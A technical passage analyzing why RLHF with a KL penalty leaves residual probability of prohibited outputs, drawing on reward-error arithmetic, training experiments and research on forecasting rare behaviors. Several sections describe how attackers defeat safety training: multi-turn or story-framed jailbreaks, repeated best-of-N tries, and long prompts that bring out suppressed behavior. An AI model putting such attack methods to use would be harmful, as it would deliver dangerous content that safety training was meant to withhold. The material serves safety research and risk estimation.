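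Even so, labeling errors are unlikely to account for the whole difference from the formula. With a budget of 1, the black-box filter has no alternatives to select from, so its 24% for the largest model is close to the model's own rate. At the running example's ratio of $c/\beta = 10$, the optimum would reach 24% only if the reference model gave an acceptable answer about once in 7,000 tries. At a ratio of 100, which the smaller *Llama 2* models would have with a reward gap of one standard deviation, the required rate would be about once in $10^{43}$ tries. The models that Dutt and colleagues tested were not trained with these settings, but no plausible reference model gives acceptable answers so rarely.

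### Outputs that the reward misses

A small error in the reward can produce a much larger leftover probability than the KL term does. Suppose the reward function fails to penalize a fraction $m$ of the prohibited probability and gives those outputs the same reward as acceptable ones. The odds formula becomes

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\left[m + (1-m)\,e^{-c/\beta}\right]$$

In the running example, if the reward misses 1% of prohibited outputs, the best policy produces prohibited outputs with a total probability of about $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$, which is 220 times the probability with a perfect reward. Nearly all of it comes from the missed outputs, which keep slightly more than their original probability. A larger penalty would not lower it, as with the unsafe responses that the *Llama 2* threshold missed.

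At this ratio of penalty to $\beta$, the misses contribute more than the KL term once the reward misses more than about one prohibited output in 22,000. In published recipes with smaller values of $\beta$, the reward would have to be even more accurate for the KL term to contribute more than the misses.

The effect is much worse on the hostile prompt, where the reference model gives prohibited outputs 99.9% of the time. If the reward fails to penalize 1% of these, the unpenalized prohibited outputs have about 1% of the reference probability, while acceptable answers have only 0.1%. The best policy therefore gives a prohibited output 91% of the time, compared with 4.3% under a perfect reward. Fine-tuning mostly replaces penalized prohibited outputs with unpenalized ones.

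Both calculations assume that the reward gives a missed output the same score as an acceptable answer. If it scores missed outputs 0.5 higher, exponential reweighting multiplies their odds relative to acceptable answers by $e^5$, or about 148. In the running example, the probability of a prohibited output then rises to 1.5%, higher than before fine-tuning.

Learned reward models are especially likely to make such mistakes on unfamiliar text. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) cites experiments in which reward models were unreliable outside their training distribution, and measurements of how the gap between a learned reward and a stronger reward grows as a policy optimizes the learned reward. Training can therefore expose errors that were too rare to matter in the reference model's outputs.

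In all these cases, exponential reweighting still correctly describes the best policy for the reward that the developers used. The failure is that this reward differs from the one they intended. The suppression factor $e^{-c/\beta}$ does not apply to an output that received no penalty.

### Prompts outside the training set

The theorem gives the best policy for each prompt separately, whereas training maximizes an average over the prompts in a dataset. A prompt missing from the dataset has no weight in that average, so the model's answers to it don't affect the objective. Those answers depend on how the network generalizes from the prompts it was trained on.

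Imperfect generalization can easily produce more prohibited outputs than the formula predicts. Suppose training has no effect on one prompt in 1,000, and the reference model gives prohibited outputs 1% of the time on every prompt. Those unaffected prompts alone would contribute $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ to the overall rate, about 22 times the formula's prediction. If they were all like the hostile prompt, they would contribute $1.0 \times 10^{-3}$.

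People who attack a model look for such prompts. Dutt and colleagues describe attacks that approach a harmful request gradually over several turns, or place it inside a story. A safety dataset may contain the direct request but not these versions, so a penalty that suppresses the harmful answer to the direct request may not suppress it for the others. Because adversarial tests look for prompts that cause failures, they are useful for finding failures but poor for estimating how often ordinary users would encounter them.

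### Stopping before the optimum

Developers also stop training before the policy reaches its optimum. Zhao describes PPO as only an approximate optimizer of the KL-regularized objective. A policy's objective value falls below the maximum by $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from the optimal policy, by the identity used to prove the formula. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) averages this shortfall over prompts.

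We can use this to calculate how common prohibited outputs could be in a run that looks almost finished. In the running example, training can improve the objective by about 0.0090. A run that achieved 99% of this improvement would have a shortfall of $9.0 \times 10^{-5}$, which corresponds to a KL divergence of $9.0 \times 10^{-4}$ nats from the optimum. If all of that divergence came from making prohibited outputs more likely, their probability could be as high as $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$, almost 400 times the optimal rate.

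Even a run that achieved 99.99% of the possible improvement in the objective could produce prohibited outputs 12 times as often as the optimal policy. The objective is therefore a poor guide to whether the probability of these outputs has fallen to the formula's value. Softmax gradients also weaken as an output becomes rare, so training is likely to end before the probability falls that far.

### A network that cannot represent the optimum

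Dymetman's three-token example shows what can happen when the optimum lies outside the set of policies that a network can represent. Each token in a sequence is 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid. However, the policy's last token can depend only on the middle one.

Valid sequences have reward 1 and invalid ones 0. Because there are few sequences, Dymetman calculated the objective and its gradient exactly, then trained the policy for 8,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The table shows the formula's rate of invalid sequences alongside the sequences the trained policy preferred.

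| $\beta$ | Invalid sequences at the unrestricted optimum | Trained policy's main sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 000: 37%, with the rest spread over many |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 000: 63%, 111: 20%, 222: 14% |
| 0.1 | $8.4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 000: 97%, 020: 1.7%, 010: 0.5% |
| 0.05 | $3.8 \times 10^{-9}$ | 000: 99.3% |
| 0.01 | $6.9 \times 10^{-44}$ | 000: 99.6% |

As $\beta$ falls, the share of valid sequences approaches 100%, but the policy collapses onto a single sequence. The unrestricted optimum would approach the filtered model, which keeps all nine valid sequences. At $\beta = 0.2$, the policy satisfies the rule simply by repeating the first token twice. At smaller values of $\beta$, it also almost always starts with 0.

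The policy's limited form cannot fully explain the collapse, although Dymetman attributes the collapse mainly to it. The policy could always start and end with 0 and choose any middle token. It would then produce the valid sequences 000, 010 and 020 in the reference model's proportions. This is closer to the reference than always producing 000, so it scores higher on the objective at any positive $\beta$. The limited form prevents the policy from covering all nine valid sequences at once, but the optimizer must be what reduces three sequences to one.

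Another of Dymetman's experiments supports this reading. A policy that could represent the optimum also collapsed when trained at small $\beta$, because the strong early incentive for validity pushed it towards a single sequence. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate $\beta$ substantially reduced the collapse.

The remaining probability on invalid sequences is also mostly a sign of unfinished training. At $\beta = 0.02$, the policy still put an average of 0.4% of its probability on invalid sequences across eight random reference models, while the formula predicts less than $10^{-21}$. The policy's limited form does not require this leftover, since the policy can give 000 a probability arbitrarily close to 1. Training ran for 8,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, which amounts to 800 of the time units used earlier for softmax gradients. After that long, the two-option approximation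 leaves about 0.06% on the wrong option. Each sequence involves several choices, so slow softmax training would leave roughly a few tenths of a percent in total.

### Good answers that training loses

Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems provides another test. With a pass-or-fail reward, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, which is at least 1. Wu and colleagues prove that, under the formula, the chance of finding at least one correct answer in any number of independent tries cannot fall, but they found that it sometimes falls in real models.

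One study compared models before and after reinforcement learning by their empirical support, the set of questions a model answers correctly at least once in a fixed number of samples. This set depends on the number of samples and the decoding rule, and it differs from support in the mathematical sense.

One of the trained models was ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model whose training included a KL term and periodic resets of the reference model. Its starting model solved 2,563 of the test questions within budgets of 1,024 samples or more. ProRL still solved 2,400 of these, failed on the other 163, and solved 36 new ones. Across six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the trained models still solved between 93% and 99% of the questions solved before training, and each failed on more previously solved questions than it newly solved.

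The losses may not show up when a model gets one try per question. On the leg_counting task, ProRL answered 28% of questions correctly on the first try, compared with 4% for its starting model. With 1,024 tries per question, the starting model reached 40% and ProRL reached 30%. ProRL had already reached 30% by its second try, so the next 1,022 tries solved no additional questions. Other tasks followed the formula more closely. On hard graph-coloring problems, training raised first-try accuracy from 12% to 96%, and both models solved every problem within 2,048 tries.

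Chance explains some of the changes, since a question with a very low success rate may be solved in one set of samples and missed in another. But losses outnumber gains, and chance alone would tend to produce the opposite if training had only raised success rates, as the formula predicts. Correct answers that training seldom samples can lose probability when updates favor more common ones, as happens with rare options under softmax.

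The comparison still has weaknesses. Wu and colleagues assume in their proof that outputs are sampled directly from the model, but in their experiments they used a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95, so truncation may have removed tokens that some rare solutions needed. Their checkers may also accept correct final answers reached by faulty reasoning, and over thousands of tries, even rare mistakes of this kind can add a question to a model's empirical support.

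A model may also still have some chance of solving a lost question. If it fails 8,192 times in a row, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about $3.7 \times 10^{-4}$. This is roughly 800 times the running example's leftover probability, so 8,192 samples are too few to show whether an output is as rare as the formula predicts.

The training method seems to affect how many solutions disappear. When both methods started from the same model and dataset, supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of solvable questions on all six mathematics benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, DAPO solved 41% on the first try, compared with 36% for supervised fine-tuning. With 256 tries, DAPO solved 55% and supervised fine-tuning solved 67%. DAPO has no KL term, so its lost solutions do not directly contradict the formula. The solutions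 lost in ProRL are more relevant because its training included a KL term.

There is also evidence that training can make new solutions accessible. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu et al., 2025) cites the ProRL developers' report of solutions that sampling the starting model could not reach. Tu and colleagues also warn that many comparisons give the trained model more attempts than the original, and that apparent gains often shrink when both get the same number. Wu and colleagues gave both models the same number of attempts, so their finding of net losses is more informative than a comparison of first-try accuracy.

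### How much comes from the KL term?

Changing the ratio of the penalty to $\beta$ would help separate these causes. In the running example, raising the ratio from 10 to 20 makes the leftover probability predicted by the formula about 22,000 times smaller. If the reward fails to penalize 1% of prohibited outputs, the same change reduces the total leftover probability by less than half a percent, because it doesn't affect the unpenalized outputs.

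In Dymetman's small experiment, reducing $\beta$ eventually had almost no effect on the remaining probability, which by then had another cause. Between $\beta = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the rate of invalid sequences given by the formula falls by more than 34 orders of magnitude, but the total share of all sequences other than 000 in the trained policy fell only from 0.7% to 0.4%.

With a 1% miss rate, the KL term accounts for most of the remaining prohibited probability only when the ratio of the penalty to the KL coefficient is below about 4.6. The published recipes compared earlier have ratios of 10 or more. Even at 10, a model trained to the optimum would have less than half a percent of its remaining prohibited probability on outputs the reward correctly penalized.

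## When does a small leftover probability matter?

A small probability of a prohibited output matters if a model gives enough responses for the output to appear, or if a different prompt can make that output much more likely.

### Many responses

If each response independently has probability $p$ of being prohibited, the probability that $N$ responses include at least one prohibited output is $1-(1-p)^N$, and the expected number of prohibited outputs is $Np$. At the running example's optimum, $p$ is $4.6 \times 10^{-7}$, so the chance of at least one prohibited output passes 50% after about 1.5 million responses. A billion responses would contain about 460 on average. Deployed language models process billions of queries a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

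To keep the chance of any prohibited output in a billion responses at 1%, $p$ must be about $10^{-11}$. In the running example, this requires raising the penalty from 1 to 2.07.

Real prompts do not share one value of $p$, because the reference model's odds differ between prompts and so does the effect of training. If a model answers $N$ prompts once each, the chance of at least one prohibited output is

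$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i) \approx 1-\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)$$

where the approximation holds if every $p_i$ is small. A few large terms can dominate the sum. If one prompt in 10,000 is like the hostile prompt, with its optimal rate of 4.3%, a billion responses would contain about 4,300 prohibited outputs from the hostile prompts and 460 from all the others. Yet a test of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts would include no hostile ones about 90% of the time.

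### Forecasting from a smaller test

Jones and colleagues try to predict the riskiest queries in a large deployment from a much smaller test. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows a given behavior. They then apply extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. The method assumes that $-\log Q(n)$ follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies it by the same factor. The software fits this law to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extrapolates to larger $n$. For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. Then $-\log Q$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. If the pattern continues, the riskiest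 query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 has one of about 1.7%.

The main tests used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's token probabilities without waiting for the model to produce the sentence.

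On average, the forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, was off by a factor of about 250. The new method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of its misses must have been very large. It underestimated the value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

The chance of at least one harmful output in a deployment can be high even when no single query is very risky, because many small probabilities add up. The worst prompts often, but not always, account for most of the total. Forecasts of this chance were off by a factor of about 20 when the test had 1,000 queries.

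These forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source, but Jones and colleagues point out that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. The study's simulated deployments were also at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, whereas a real deployment may be millions of times larger.

### Events too rare to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) benchmarks methods for estimating very small probabilities. The task is to estimate how often a particular token would be a model's top choice when the input is a random sequence of tokens. Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They found the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight sources, while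 each estimation method could use only about 65,000.

The model always picks its top token in this task, so the randomness comes from the prompts. The leftover probability instead describes randomness in the responses to a single prompt. A deployed system usually has both kinds of randomness.

One approach to the task is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. Wu and Hilton build this distribution by multiplying each input's probability by the exponential of a score and rescaling. This is the same exponential reweighting as before, but used to find rare outputs instead of suppressing them. Another approach fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and extends it into the tail. Importance sampling was more accurate in their tests, but it relies on finding inputs that trigger the event.

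In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The original scoring rule gives a zero estimate an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton had avoided this by adjusting the estimates using the true values, which nobody would have in a real deployment. Parulekar and Liu designed a rule that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

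They also built a new estimator, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, it beat the best older activation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the older method won because it tends to overestimate. The right estimator therefore depends on whether underestimating or overestimating the risk is worse.

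The "true" values are themselves uncertain at the bottom of the range. An output with probability $10^{-9}$ is expected only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a standard error of 48%. The experiments also cover only single tokens in tiny models, so they do not show that anyone can measure a one-in-a-billion rate of harmful answers in a full-sized chat model. Parulekar and Liu describe a closer attempt by Angell and colleagues, who estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a fixed prompt by sampling from a less safe version of the model and correcting for the difference. This needs far fewer samples than ordinary testing.

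### Repeated tries at the same request

Someone who wants a prohibited output can simply ask again. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each harmful request its own probability of success per try. They assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, here $a$ and $b$. For large $N$, the share of requests that succeed at least once in $N$ tries is then approximately

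$$1-\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. One of their simulations uses $a = 0.4$ and $b = 4$. A single try then succeeds 9% of the time on average, 100 tries succeed at least once on nearly three quarters of requests, and 1,000 tries succeed on 89%. If every request had the same 9% chance, 100 tries would almost certainly succeed on all of them. Growth is slower here because some requests have success probabilities close to zero, and a smaller $a$ means more such requests.

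The researchers tested the formula on 159 harmful requests, with 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A baseline that assumed each request's true success rate equaled its observed rate had an error of 12.04 points, partly because it treated a request with no successes in 100 tries as impossible. The ranking of attacks could also change with more tries, as when one attack had a lower success rate than another on a single try but a higher one by 15 tries.

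The formula approaches 100% as $N$ grows, whatever the data, because using a Beta distribution means assuming that the success probability is not exactly zero, which a thousand tries cannot test.

### How much a prompt can undo

Changing the prompt can raise the probability of a prohibited output far more than retrying can. At the optimum, the penalty lowers the log odds of a prohibited output by the same $c/\beta$ nats on every prompt, but the reference model's log odds vary with the prompt. In the Bayesian reading, they vary because the prompt is evidence about what kind of text comes next. A prompt that raises the reference log odds by $c/\beta$ nats cancels the penalty.

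In the running example, the penalty lowers the log-odds of prohibited outputs by 10 nats, but the hostile prompt raises the reference's log-odds by 11.5 nats compared with the ordinary prompt. The best policy therefore gives prohibited outputs more often on the hostile prompt than the untrained reference does on the ordinary one.

A finite penalty therefore provides a fixed safety margin, though it can be very large. At a $c/\beta$ of 100, the reference model would have to favor prohibited outputs by $e^{100}$ to 1 before the best policy produced them half the time. The odds formula alone does not imply that any prompt can make the reference model favor them that strongly. That would require a further assumption about how far a prompt can move the reference odds.

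### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, make such an assumption and prove that a long enough prompt can bring out a suppressed behavior. They use the letters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for two quantities that are here called $w$ and $d$, since their $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL coefficient. The theorem has four premises:

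1. Every sentence has a true behavior score between −1 (very bad) and 1 (very good).
2. The model's distribution over whole texts, including the prompt, is a mixture of a bad component and a good one, $P = wP_- + (1-w)P_+$, with $w$ above zero.
3. The bad component stays bad. Whatever the prompt, the average score of its next sentence is at most $\gamma$, a negative number.
4. The components stay distinguishable. In text drawn from the bad component, each further sentence favors that component over the good one by more than $d$ nats on average.

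Under these premises, for any small $\varepsilon$ there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below $\gamma + \varepsilon$. The prompt needs a length of about

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{w} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right) \text{ sentences.}$$

The proof uses Bayes' rule, by which a prompt $s$ multiplies the odds of the bad component by $P_-(s)/P_+(s)$. Some prompts increase the log of this ratio by at least $d$ nats per sentence, so with enough sentences they can make the bad component likely for any $w > 0$.

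If $w$ is the running example's leftover probability, $d$ is 5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the formula gives a required length of about four sentences. Raising $c/\beta$ from 10 to 1,000 would add 990 nats, or 198 sentences. This length grows in proportion to the penalty and becomes infinite only if $w$ is zero. Sampling $n$ answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only $(\log n)/d$ sentences.

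#### Do real models meet the premises?

The demanding requirement is a bad component that stays bad after every prompt, since any distribution can be written as a mixture. A positive leftover probability does not guarantee such a component. For example, a model might make each sentence an insult with probability one in a million, regardless of context. No prompt makes insults more common, and the probability of a long run of insults shrinks exponentially with its length, so this model has no persistently insulting component of fixed weight.

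Wolf and colleagues conclude that training is unsafe against adversarial prompts if it "attenuates an undesired behavior but does not remove it altogether". The insult example shows that this conclusion depends on the mixture premises, not just on a positive probability.

A mixture is still a plausible approximation for a pretrained model. Some authors in its training text are consistently abusive, and a model that imitates authors can learn to continue a text in the same voice. If the reference model is such a mixture, and only its bad component gives prohibited outputs, the best policy keeps the mixture structure but lowers the bad component's log-odds by $c/\beta$ nats. An actual fine-tuned network may not keep this structure. For example, it could learn to refuse whenever the prompt looks abusive, so that stronger evidence for the bad component would no longer lead to worse answers.

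The experiments used the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Since nobody knows how to extract a model's true components, the researchers fine-tuned a copy to show the bad behavior and used it as a stand-in for the bad component. They tested attitudes such as disagreeableness and opposition to immigration. Plausible values were 5 to 20 nats per sentence for $d$ and 18 to 30 nats for $\log(1/w)$. For disagreeableness, the fitted values implied that about three sentences of context would be enough to turn the chat model's behavior negative, and it did turn negative at about that length.

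This is good evidence that a short context can overcome chat training on some attitudes. It is weaker evidence for the mixture, because a model that only imitated the style of its context could behave the same way. It also doesn't show whether dangerous instructions are as easy to bring out.

The estimate of $d$ for the pretrained model was about a fifth of the estimate for the chat model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF may make bad behavior rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

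### Does the KL term anchor the policy to harmful behavior?

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) also argue in *Mission Impossible* that attacks through the prompt are unavoidable, and they attribute this directly to the KL term. They separate a prompt's topic from its wording and let the attacker change only the wording. For a harmful topic, the model has $n$ possible outputs, of which $h$ are harmful, and they assume for the proof that safety training has not removed the harmful ones. An attack succeeds if the total probability of the harmful outputs reaches a threshold $\tau$. The attacker can shift the model's output distribution by a distance of up to $\varepsilon$.

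Across the models that training might produce, the chance that an attack succeeds is at least

$$1 - G\left[1-\Phi\left(u+\varepsilon\sqrt{n-1}\right)\right], \qquad u \approx \frac{h-1-(n-1)\tau}{\sqrt{(n-1)\tau(1-\tau)}}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. $G$ measures how densely the trained models cluster among the distributions that the attacker cannot make harmful, compared with an even spread over all distributions. The bound rises with the number of harmful outputs and with the attacker's reach.

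However, as Su and colleagues state, the bound is informative only if $G$ is small enough. If training placed every model beyond the attacker's reach, $G$ would be so large that the bound would be zero or negative. The theorem shows that attacks succeed unless training concentrates models strongly in the safe region, but it does not rule out such training.

One argument is that the KL penalty keeps harmful outputs within the policy's support, even at the optimum, because the reference model often responds harmfully to harmful prompts. This is correct, but a softmax network would give those outputs nonzero probability even without the penalty. The more serious problem is how likely they remain, since the optimal policy's log-odds of a harmful response equal the reference model's, which are high on such prompts, minus $c/\beta$ nats.

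Su and colleagues therefore change the reference term. For harmful prompts only, they compute the reference probabilities on a safer version of the prompt, $x_s$, such as the original with an instruction to follow ethical standards in front. The policy still receives the original prompt $x$. The optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_s)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

If the safer version lowered the reference model's rate on the hostile prompt from 99.9% to 50%, the best policy's rate would fall from 4.3% to 0.0045%. The researchers also prove that the change can completely erase only those harmful outputs to which the reference model gives zero probability on the safer prompt, but a softmax reference model gives every output a nonzero probability.

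They tested the idea with direct preference optimization (DPO). The table gives the average success rate of 11 types of attack on two sets of harmful requests, together with a helpfulness score out of 10.

| Model | HarmBench | AdvBench | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 44.5% | 40.1% | 6.3 |
| Standard DPO | 42.0% | 28.4% | 6.8 |
| DPO with the changed reference term | 37.0% | 20.9% | 6.6 |

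The last row shows results for the most effective of four safety instructions. With the least effective one, attacks succeeded 41.9% and 29.0% of the time, about the same as with standard DPO. When the researchers applied the four instructions to every prompt, including harmless ones, attacks succeeded more often than under standard DPO in seven of eight comparisons. This effect presumably comes from the network's shared parameters, which the formula leaves out.

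All these tests used greedy decoding, so the successful attacks found prompts that made each token of the harmful output the most probable next token, rather than relying on chance to sample an unlikely output.

### Is a small enough probability acceptable?

A developer could reasonably reply that a strict limit on the failure rate is enough, because no engineered system has a failure probability of exactly zero. The expected harm is the number of responses times the rate of prohibited outputs times the harm each one does. If the prohibited output is a stray insult, 460 cases in a billion responses probably do less harm than the model's ordinary factual mistakes. An exact zero would also be barely better than a sufficiently low rate. At a rate of $10^{-30}$, a system that gave a billion responses a day for a million years would almost certainly never produce the output. Some objectives that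 give exact zeros also remove good answers, which may be worse.

This argument is persuasive when each occurrence does limited harm, users are not trying to cause one, and the estimated rate holds for the prompts people actually send. It is less persuasive for dangerous instructions, because someone who wants them needs only one success, can try many times, and chooses the prompt. A limit on the average rate then offers little protection, and a useful limit has to cover the worst prompts an attacker could find.

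Wu and Hilton also consider behavior so catastrophic that even one occurrence would be unacceptable. A numerical limit can still make sense, but it has to apply to the whole deployment, such as a 1% chance of any occurrence in a billion responses, or a rate of about $10^{-11}$ per response. In the running example, a penalty of about 2 would meet this limit at the optimum. Confirming it would be much harder. By sampling alone, a tester would need about 300 billion responses without any prohibited ones to establish a rate below $10^{-11}$ with 95% confidence, and the result would apply only to the mix of prompts in the test.
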